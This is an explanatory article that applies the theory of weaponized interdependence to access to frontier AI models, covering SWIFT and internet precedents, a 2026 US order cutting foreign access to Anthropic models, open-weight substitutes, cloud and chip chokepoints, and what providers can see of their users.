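# Weaponized interdependence and access to frontier AI

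## The theory and the services it is applied to

Weaponized interdependence is a theory in international relations about how a state can use global economic networks to coerce others. Many of these networks run through a few hubs that many others depend on, such as a payment system or a dominant cloud company. A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it and deny others its use. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) developed the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* through two cases, bank messaging and the internet. Scholars have since applied it to microchips and to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The theory had a direct test in AI on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as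 Rozenshtein (2026) reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman use terms from network science to describe economic networks. A node is an actor or a place, such as a bank or an internet exchange. A tie is a connection between two nodes, and a node's degree is its number of ties. In real economic networks, a few nodes have very many ties and most have few, whereas most nodes would have a similar degree if ties formed at random.

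Part of the explanation is preferential attachment, which means that a newcomer to a network is more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections. In the simplest model, which the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, the chance that a newcomer picks a given node is k/K, where k is that node's degree and K is the sum of the degrees of all nodes. A node with a hundred ties is then a hundred times as likely to gain the next one as a node with a single tie, so early leads grow. Network effects also concentrate connections, since a messaging service is worth more to each bank the more banks already use it. Firms at the center also see more transactions and deal with more partners, and newcomers connect to them partly to learn from them. Farrell and Newman's argument depends only on the resulting inequality in connections, whether its exact statistical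 shape is a power law, a log-normal curve or something else.

Once a hub exists, it is hard for any one user to leave by itself. A challenger must offer something better and also persuade many users to move together. Farrell and Newman therefore expect hubs to last over the short and medium term, but not indefinitely, because users stay locked in only while the benefits of staying outweigh the drawbacks. They also observe that hubs cluster in the advanced industrial economies, above all in the United States, because American and other Western firms led innovation during the most recent wave of globalization. Companies built these hubs to gain efficiency and market power, without planning a tool of foreign policy that governments could later use.

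### Two effects, two conditions

A hub's operator is a company or association whose offices, staff and machines are subject to some state's law. That state can order the operator to hand over records or turn a user away. Because users have no good way around the hub, an order to one operator can affect people and firms that have no other connection to that state.

The panopticon effect is Farrell and Newman's name for the power to gather information from what passes through a hub. They took the word from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalize others' use of the hub. The two are hard to use on the same target at the same time. Surveillance works best when the target is unaware of it and keeps using the hub, but exclusion is immediately obvious to the target and ends the flow of information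 about it.

States' use of economic networks to gather information and cut off adversaries is not new. Before the First World War, Britain was the center of world trade, finance and insurance, and its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Britain also held a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and planned to use this against its enemies' economies. Germany responded to British control of the undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

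To use either effect, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able and willing to use that jurisdiction. This requires an agency with the powers and the expertise, and no law, norm or domestic opposition strong enough to stop it. Newman argued in Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020) that economic size is no substitute, noting that China and Japan have big markets but in many areas lack the American hold over global networks. Where several states share jurisdiction over the hubs, they have to act together. A state with jurisdiction but only some of the institutions may be capable of surveillance but not exclusion, or the reverse.

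### SWIFT

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, carries payment instructions between banks. Banks previously sent these instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system and hoped to sell it to others. Its American competitors and a number of European banks did not want to depend on a rival, so they created SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels, away from the contest between New York and London. In 1977, the year of its first message, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 nearly all banks depended on SWIFT, which served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

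In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and it held out for the rest of the decade. It had allies in Washington. In an interview with Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell recalled that the US Treasury then saw it as part of its job to protect the financial system from America's own security agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury changed sides and subpoenaed the data. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records at a data center in Virginia, and for years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT had already dominated bank messaging before 2001, but the United States had lacked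 an institution willing to press it.

Cutting Iranian institutions off from SWIFT came a decade later and required both American and European action. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a private American campaign, wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons program. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed the US government to sanction SWIFT itself. In March the European Union, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran, prohibited financial messaging companies from serving listed Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Iran made its return to the system a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement provided for it.

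Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have done this alone. The EU makes decisions slowly and by agreement among its members, and it had no counterpart to the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury agency that administers US sanctions. The United States was dealing with an organization located mainly in Europe. The events of 2018 support their doubt about Europe more than their doubt about the United States. When the United States left the Iran agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions, the EU objected, and SWIFT still removed key Iranian institutions, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The threat of penalties achieved much of what formal authority would have, but it also led European politicians to discuss payment channels of their own.

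In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) still describes the EU as the one major economic power that has trouble with chokepoints. He attributes this to the EU's division of authority between national governments and common institutions.

### The internet

Engineers designed the internet without a center, so that data could take another path if one was blocked, but commercial growth centralized it. By the time Farrell and Newman wrote, roughly 300 cables carried 97 percent of the traffic between continents, exchange points in large cities joined the networks of different providers, and a few American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. They cite an estimate that 70 percent of web traffic passed through Northern Virginia. The United States had firmer jurisdiction over this network than over SWIFT and did not need an ally's consent.

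The United States also had the institutions it needed for surveillance. Under a program called PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records on people who were not Americans. Telecommunications companies such as AT&T helped the National Security Agency (NSA) copy large amounts of traffic from the internet's main lines. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called it "a home game for us". European governments also spied, but they had fewer hubs on their territory, so they learned less and relied on what the United States chose to share.

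The US government had no way to make internet companies expel foreign users that compared with its power over banks. Since the 1990s it had largely left online business to regulate itself, and a 1996 law shielded websites from liability for what their users posted. It also had little desire to force companies to exclude people. Successive administrations thought that an open internet spread democracy and suited American business. They wanted other governments not to interfere with it, which was hard to ask while interfering themselves. In 2009 a US official did ask Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown during protests in Iran, but the request caused controversy and officials did not publicly repeat it.

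A lack of tools and a belief that openness was beneficial could therefore each explain the restraint, and this case alone can't show how much each contributed. The difference matters for the future because a government that lacks a tool can acquire one, as the Treasury did with bank records, while a government that benefits from openness has a reason to hold back even after it has the tool.

Farrell and Newman call their two histories a plausibility probe. The histories are good evidence that the mechanism exists, since it appears in two networks that observers had thought decentralized, and the contrast between them supports the claim about institutions. But both are mostly about the United States, and two cases cannot show how often a state that holds a hub gets what it wants.

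### Trade dependence and embargoes

Scholars had long known that dependence creates power. In *Power and Interdependence*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye explained that a country that relies on another for some good, and has no ready substitute, is open to pressure from its supplier. This asymmetric interdependence holds between two countries, and the dependent one can escape by finding another seller. Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked at first like the hub of many global networks, but thought there were several possible hubs and that the imbalances would shrink as missing connections filled in. Farrell and Newman predict the opposite, at least for the medium term.

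In their theory, a state that controls a hub can also interfere with a payment between two other countries, even if neither trades with it. Farrell and Newman argue that Iran could have turned to other partners if the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets to it. Daniel Drezner, an American scholar of economic sanctions, edited a 2021 volume on the theory, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*. He argues there that a country has more ways out of a relationship with one partner than out of a system that everyone else uses.

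In an ordinary embargo, a state withholds its own goods or closes its own market. Such measures tend to work when the demands are clear, other states join in, no outside power supports the target, and the two sides do not expect further conflict. Drezner thinks that control of a hub makes several of these conditions less important. A state can act without allies, and rivals will struggle to rescue the target because they would have to build a competing network from scratch. The measure also costs the state less, which makes it easier to use against friendly states. Drezner concludes that hubs make attempts at coercion more likely but leave the odds of success about the same. American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had produced no concessions when he wrote, although the threat of penalties had changed the behavior of European allies.

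An American company's AI model becomes more like SWIFT as foreign businesses build products on it and have no comparable alternative. Without that dependence, the company selling access resembles any other exporter, and an order to stop selling resembles an embargo.

### Drezner's definition and his doubts

Drezner defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor's position in an "embedded network" gives it a bargaining advantage over the other members of what he calls a contained system. The actor need not be a state, so the definition can include companies, which in AI control most of the means of cutting off access.

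He accepts that the phenomenon is real but disputes how common it is. He complains that officials and commentators now describe almost anything as weaponized, including situations that have little to do with networks, and warns of "conceptual stretching". Russia had uneven results when it used its control of gas pipelines to press its neighbors. Fears that China would exploit its place in medical supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude the oil market because it has too many sellers and buyers for any single point of control.

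Successful cases are scarce in energy and transport generally. Drezner's explanation is that governments and state companies such as Russia's Gazprom built many of those networks, so potential members saw the danger and were wary of joining. Networks created by private firms or nonprofits cause less suspicion. He also suggests that this kind of power may arise only where the state at the center has not yet noticed that it has it. The longer that state leaves a hub alone, the safer others feel relying on it. On this account, the first use of a hub is especially damaging because it ends the sense of safety that drew users in.

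His other doubt is that power resting on a hub is fragile when a new technology could displace the hub. States then hesitate to use that power, and targets have more reason to look for a way around the hub. Networks that require massive fixed investment are less exposed to this risk. Frontier AI's enormously expensive data centers make its hubs harder to displace, but a leading model can still lose its place within months.

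### How a foreign user reaches a frontier model

A company in Toronto that uses an American frontier model depends on chips, a data center, the model's weights, an interface and a customer account. Access can fail at any of them, and different people control each.

The chips come from a supply chain with very few firms at its critical stages. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Nvidia combines the leading AI processors with software widely adopted by developers, Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the high-speed memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Farrell recounts how American pressure on Europe keeps those machines out of China. A government can block sales of chips, the equipment that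 makes them or the software for designing them if its law or influence reaches the seller. No country controls the whole chain, because American designers need Asian factories and those factories need foreign equipment. A ban on chips also takes longer to affect a country that already owns some, because those chips keep working.

Chips and the data centers that house them are together usually called compute. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites earlier research arguing that compute is unusually easy to govern because large installations are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, regulators can count chips, and few firms make them. A small number of cloud companies rent out data-center capacity around the world. They can refuse customers, and their home governments can order them to. The government of the country where a data center is located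 has power over the machines inside, but this does not give it the right to run someone else's model on them.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its response to any input. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. The developers of the leading American models generally keep the weights to themselves or place them with a cloud partner, so the customer in Toronto never gets a copy. The customer buys an AI service, meaning access to a model on the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and the provider can end that access.

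An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Examples include the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which Lawfare places at or near the frontier. Nobody can recall the copies once they circulate, and users can train out the safeguards, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out. Users still need compute to run the models.

The interface carries requests to the model and returns its answers. It can be a chat application or a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software use the model. Most of the world gets its frontier AI through these interfaces. The United States and China control about ninety percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research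 institute. Some customers connect directly to the developer and others through a cloud platform, but the developer can withdraw a model from both groups at once.

The last and most precise place to stop access is the account, which identifies the customer. A provider can close one account, or all the accounts registered in one country, without affecting the rest. Precision depends on how much the provider knows about its users. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to an order based on nationality by disabling both models for all customers, according to a company statement in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026).

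Companies can use most of these powers without instructions. They decide who gets scarce capacity and on what license terms, and which countries to serve at all (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). A government needs a legal instrument to direct these companies, and in the United States the main one is export control. Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or, under US rules, to release controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. American officials had used them on chips for years before the Commerce Department applied them to the use of a deployed model. Bullock (2026), in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, explains that step as a demand for individual licenses.

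### Two questions about use

A cutoff is a government-ordered end to foreign access to an AI service or compute. Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by carrying out or threatening a cutoff. A state has leverage only if the users have no adequate substitute in the short run. A chokepoint is a hub that users cannot adequately replace in the short run and that a state can order closed.

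Farrell told Krugman that weaponized interdependence is not stable unless the state that practices it is extremely careful, because the more it uses its chokepoints, the more others defend themselves or retaliate. A customer or government that fears a cutoff can move to another supplier or build its own capacity (exit). If enough of them do so, the hub's leverage declines (erosion). Four days after the order to Anthropic, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted whether they could depend on American AI.

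This raises the question of whether cutting off foreign users of frontier AI, or threatening to, weakens a government's leverage over them, and whether foreseeing that loss deters governments from cutting access.

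## Whether frontier AI is a chokepoint

A country can lead a market without holding a chokepoint. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) proposed three tests for a chokepoint. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must have a near-monopoly. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. The controlling side must also be able to hurt the target badly without doing much harm to itself. Fishman warned that a government that tries to weaponize a false chokepoint will fail and drive business away from its own companies.

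### What the tests require

Fishman expects a country that controls a chokepoint to have close to 90 percent of the market. The dollar is part of nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so a country that lost all its American customers could still sell almost everywhere else.

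Even a large market share gives little power if others can soon make the product. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American factories met less than a tenth of demand. China then restricted exports to protect its own supply, and American shops ran out. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. Rare earths are much harder to replace, because a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production.

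Fishman also uses rare earths to illustrate leverage. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and rare-earth magnets in 2024, but researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. American tariffs on Canada lack this imbalance. Canada sends over 75 percent of its exports to the United States and has nowhere else to send much of it, but American refineries, power grids and car factories depend on Canadian supplies. The US government eventually exempted most Canadian goods.

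Shortly before the June 2026 order, Fishman counted AI chips among the chokepoints that the United States already held, but said only that American AI models could become one if their developers kept their lead. *Economic Warfare and Military Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats substitution as a matter of degree that depends on how quickly and cheaply an adversary can adjust. That approach suits AI better, since the speed and cost of adjusting differ between models, data centers and chips.

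### Who supplies frontier models

Although the leading models come from only two countries, the market for them looks fairly competitive by the usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the use of frontier models at about 1,150, which is what eight or nine equal firms would score.

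This index counts each company separately, but a government can give the same order to every company under its law. Five American developers with 16 percent of the market each would add only 1,280 points to the index, yet the US government would have authority over 80 percent of the market. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, identify Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, as the dominant builders of the models that other software runs on.

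Adding up companies in this way assumes that the government can direct them. Weymouth (2025) doubts this in *Digital Disintegration*, describing the leading AI firms as independent centers of power that states can try to contain or recruit but cannot fully control. However, Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models after a single directive in June 2026, which is evidence against his view.

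The American share also depends on how good a model must be to count. In the October 2026 ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The United States has a near-monopoly for customers who need the best model available, but those who need only a capable one have many more choices, because Chinese companies publish the weights of their models.

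### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

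The lag grows by a day each day that nobody publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the lag came after the release. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so American developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other estimates of the lag in general ability are a little longer. In *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, the research group Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. It compares this gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

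Some of these figures may overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers can train models on public test questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main ranking so that 60 percent of the score came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Nathan Lambert, who co-founded a company that researches language models and supports open weights, thought the old ranking had overrated open-weight models, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). Training on public questions may not explain the whole change, because Artificial Analysis also added harder scientific tasks.

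The gap varies widely by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on one test of work in a computer terminal, the highest of any model. On a similar test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34 percent, while the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63 percent.

Moonshot had not yet released the weights when Artificial Analysis published this ranking on 27 October. The best downloadable models that day scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below one of Anthropic's cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot published its weights eight days later, which cut the gap to 12 points. Foreign customers had a much better fallback because one company in Beijing decided to give its model away.

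### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested how well an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and had not yet released the weights. The two bodies reported two main experiments (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One evaluation used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such work a month earlier, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the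 41 tasks.

The other experiment used a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. For each attempt, the evaluators gave the model initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so in six or seven of ten.

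The agencies called their results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. The simulated network had no active defenders. The agencies also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results exaggerate what an ordinary customer would lose by giving up an American model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a security team testing its own systems could sometimes get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses.

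It is also unclear whether the gap in this field is closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. AISI cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

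For less demanding work, the substitutes are already useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. After a cutoff, most customers would therefore still have models roughly as capable as the frontier models of three to six months earlier. Customers who need the newest abilities, for example to find security flaws before attackers do, would have no adequate substitute until other models caught up. New American releases keep reopening the gap, so a small group of users may always lack one.

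### Cloud computing

Data centers are harder to replace than models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, puts 90 percent of frontier computing power in the United States and China, leaving Europe and all other countries with the remaining 10 percent.

This estimate is about where the machines are, but ownership also matters, because an American order can apply to a data center in Frankfurt if Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle owns it. By Fishman's figures, these four companies have over 70 percent of the world's cloud market, which is a strong position but short of his 90 percent. *Artificial Intelligence* gives cloud computing a concentration index of only 1,410, again because it counts companies separately. Counting the four American companies as one supplier would raise the index to at least 4,900. European governments have responded to American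 ownership by funding "sovereign clouds" that they hope will be beyond American reach.

Building that capacity takes years, partly because data centers need so much electricity and Europe can't expand the grid as quickly as it can fund new buildings. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's supply in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, and the Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide their own generation or storage. In West London, where data centers had contributed to a shortage of grid capacity, some housing developers learned they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

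CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union backing their own AI projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. Forty percent of the countries it tracked had only one project. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that smaller states can realistically run models at home but cannot train them at the leaders' pace.

Running a model can take little hardware. VnExpress reported that Dax Raad, a software entrepreneur, estimated that a single rack of high-end Nvidia servers, costing about $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all the traffic DeepSeek's models received on 27 October through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many models. OpenRouter serves only part of the market, but a large bank or a ministry could afford such a rack. The American position in cloud computing is therefore closest to a chokepoint for those who want to train frontier models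 or serve millions of people, while a single institution running one model can more easily leave American cloud providers.

### AI chips

Of the three layers, chips come closest to meeting all of Fishman's tests. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent. Weymouth puts its share of graphics processors in data centers at 92 percent. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington can restrict its sales directly.

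Customers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming interface, which Weymouth describes as the industry's de facto standard. A buyer who switches to another brand of chip may have to rewrite AI software written for CUDA. The more people write for CUDA, the more useful Nvidia's chips become to everyone else, so this part of the AI industry does have a network effect.

A ban on chip sales hurts the target more than the seller, because the seller loses a sale while the target loses everything it would have built with the chips. But the harm comes slowly, since a country with a good stock of chips would at first lose only its ability to add computing capacity. A threat to withhold chips may therefore persuade a government planning new data centers but have little effect in a crisis lasting a few weeks.

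Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers learn to get better results from the same hardware. DeepSeek, for example, produced a competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals, although the controls did limit Chinese companies' computing power. These are good reasons to expect the chokepoint to weaken over time. They count less against Fishman's claim, which is about the short term.

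Hardware still limits what a company with a good model can do. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, for example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights let others run the model on their own chips.

### How a model differs from a payment network

A bank that leaves SWIFT by itself loses its usual connection to the other members, even if its new system is faster and cheaper. China launched an alternative, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, in 2015, and Fishman says it now has about 1,700 participants, far fewer than SWIFT. By contrast, a company that stops using Claude loses only what Claude did for it, and its replacement works equally well whether or not other companies switch too.

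A little algebra makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a payment network is worth b to a bank for each other member it can reach. A network with n other members is worth bn, and a rival with m other members is worth bm. If the two are otherwise equal, a bank moving alone gains only if m is larger than n, which is impossible for a new network. For a model, let q be the value of the work it does over some period and p its price. Moving from model 1 to model 2 pays if

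q₂ − p₂ − s > q₁ − p₁

where s is the one-time cost of switching. The number of other users does not enter into it.

In the same terms, a customer who is cut off from model 1 and moves to model 2 loses (q₁ − p₁) − (q₂ − p₂) + s. The loss is small if the substitute is nearly as good, and a lower price offsets part of any difference in quality. AISI found that on cyber tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks like these, a customer might save money after paying to switch.

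The American developer, meanwhile, loses all its income from that customer. Developers need that income to train their next models, so the harm is much less one-sided than when China restricts rare earths. For users who depend on the newest abilities, q₂ may be close to zero and the leverage is real. For other users, models don't clearly meet Fishman's test of asymmetric harm, even without counting retaliation by the target.

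Where other companies build their products on a frontier model, as Ramzanali and Wheeler describe, the model resembles SWIFT because an order to its developer also interrupts those products. But these companies can leave more easily than SWIFT's users can, because each can switch models without waiting for its competitors.

### What keeps AI concentrated

AI remains concentrated mainly because of its costs. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. At that rate, a project would cost between 8 and 43 times as much after three years. A developer must also spend the money before knowing what the model will earn, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* explains. Companies with many customers can spread this expense among them.

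Large companies that also own a cloud business can reserve scarce processors for themselves, offer credits to software developers and add their own models to products people already use. Smaller models, open weights and cheaper computing have made it easier for new firms to enter, but those firms still need chips, data centers and a way to reach customers.

Customers can also find it costly to switch once they have built a model into their work. A company that has written instructions for one model, connected it to internal databases and tested the results for its regulator would have to repeat much of this for another. Fideres, an economic consultancy, thinks that lock-in may increasingly come from such tooling, since leads between models are usually narrow and short-lived. Lock-in raises s in the equation above and can make a cutoff very disruptive for weeks or months, but the customer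 bears the switching cost only once, and that cost is lower for a customer that has prepared in advance.

Moonshot and Z.ai pay to train their models and then publish the weights, so their users avoid the largest expense. US control over access to models is weak only as long as some developer continues to do this. If every developer kept its weights private, high training costs would make that control much firmer.

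Chinese developers may themselves depend on American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may help explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on difficult attacks. If distillation is important to their progress, a cutoff that also blocked Chinese developers from using American models could slow the development of the substitutes that other countries would turn to.

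### A European bank changes models

A bank in Frankfurt might use an American model through the developer's API to review contracts and write software. If Washington ordered the developer to end foreign access, the bank could switch to a Kimi model. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom license that lets others run it on their own infrastructure. The bank could download the weights and run them on Nvidia chips it already owns.

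| What someone could cut off | With the American model | With Kimi on the bank's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use | The developer or Washington can end access at once | Nobody can recall the copy |
| The next version | The developer or Washington can withhold it | Moonshot or Beijing can withhold it |
| The data center | Washington can order the provider to stop | Only German or EU authorities have direct power over it |
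| New and replacement chips | A ban would reach the bank through its provider | A ban would reach the bank directly, but slowly |
| Suppliers' software built on American models | Washington can interrupt it | Washington can still interrupt it |
| Dollar payments | Washington can threaten sanctions | Washington can still threaten sanctions |

The move removes the fastest of these ways to cut the bank off. Its daily work no longer depends on a decision in Washington. If the United States stops selling it chips, the bank has time to find others before its current machines wear out or become too slow.

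If the bank runs the model on machines rented from Amazon or Microsoft, even machines in Frankfurt, an American order to the cloud company could still stop the service. Many users of open-weight models rely on outside hosts. Fireworks, a Californian company that hosts such models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A customer that switches from Claude to Kimi on an American host is still within reach of American law.

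The bank also becomes dependent on China. Moonshot could keep its next weights private, or the Chinese government could tell it to. The bank's copy would keep working but fall further behind as other models improved. On Raschka's figures, a copy that was 93 days behind in December 2026 would be about 15 months behind a year later. The bank could instead download Amazon Ergo, which was about three months further behind than Kimi. Washington could not recall those weights either, but it could try to block a successor's release.

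*Sovereign by necessity?* warns that open-weight models are more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. European regulators could, for example, forbid a bank to use Chinese AI for sensitive work. The United States could also threaten the bank's access to dollars, much as American threats led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2018. The bank would then face a chokepoint in finance much stronger than the weak one it had escaped in AI.

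### Chokepoints in other countries

The United States cannot produce Nvidia's chips on its own. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that the supplies needed to make them score far higher on its concentration index than models and cloud computing do.

| Supply | Concentration index | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | China |
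| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Three Korean and American companies |

The figures for minerals count each country as one supplier, while those for models and cloud computing count companies. This exaggerates the difference in concentration between the two ends of the supply chain. Advanced packaging is highly concentrated even when counted by company, since TSMC does close to 90 percent of it.

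The Dutch and Taiwanese positions fit Fishman's idea of a chokepoint that close allies hold together. Washington can stop Nvidia from selling to a customer without help from allies. But to stop other countries from making comparable chips, it needs the Netherlands to restrict lithography machines and Taiwan to restrict manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC has 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking, by Weymouth's figures. American control over chips therefore depends partly on governments that could be cut off from AI models, since the June 2026 order affected customers in allied countries.

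China's hold on minerals used in chips and servers does not depend on American allies, and China has already used it against the United States. That hold comes mostly from processing. Gallium, for instance, is a by-product of aluminum ores that many countries have. Other countries could build refineries, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has estimated that the United States could break China's hold on rare earths within two years. Until then, the danger is that China could stop supplying these minerals altogether. Higher prices would do little damage, because the minerals are a small part of the cost of a finished chip or server.

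## What AI providers can see of their users

An AI provider receives everything that customers send to its models, so a government with authority over the provider could use it to gather information as well as to deny access. Gathering information this way would be the panopticon effect in AI. It does not require a chokepoint, because a bank that uses Claude exposes its documents to Anthropic even if it has several good alternatives.

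### What a provider records and keeps

A request to an AI model can contain a draft contract, a company's source code or an official's question about an unannounced policy, whereas a SWIFT payment message mainly identifies the parties and the amount. A coding agent also reads files and runs commands, and much of what it finds passes through the provider's computers. The provider also has account records, which at OpenAI include names, email addresses, payment information and transaction histories.

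How much of this the provider keeps depends on the customer's contract. Anthropic already stored ordinary consumers' conversations, but some organizations had arranged "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs. Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), prompts and outputs must be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. When a customer uses Fable 5 through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the records stay with that company.

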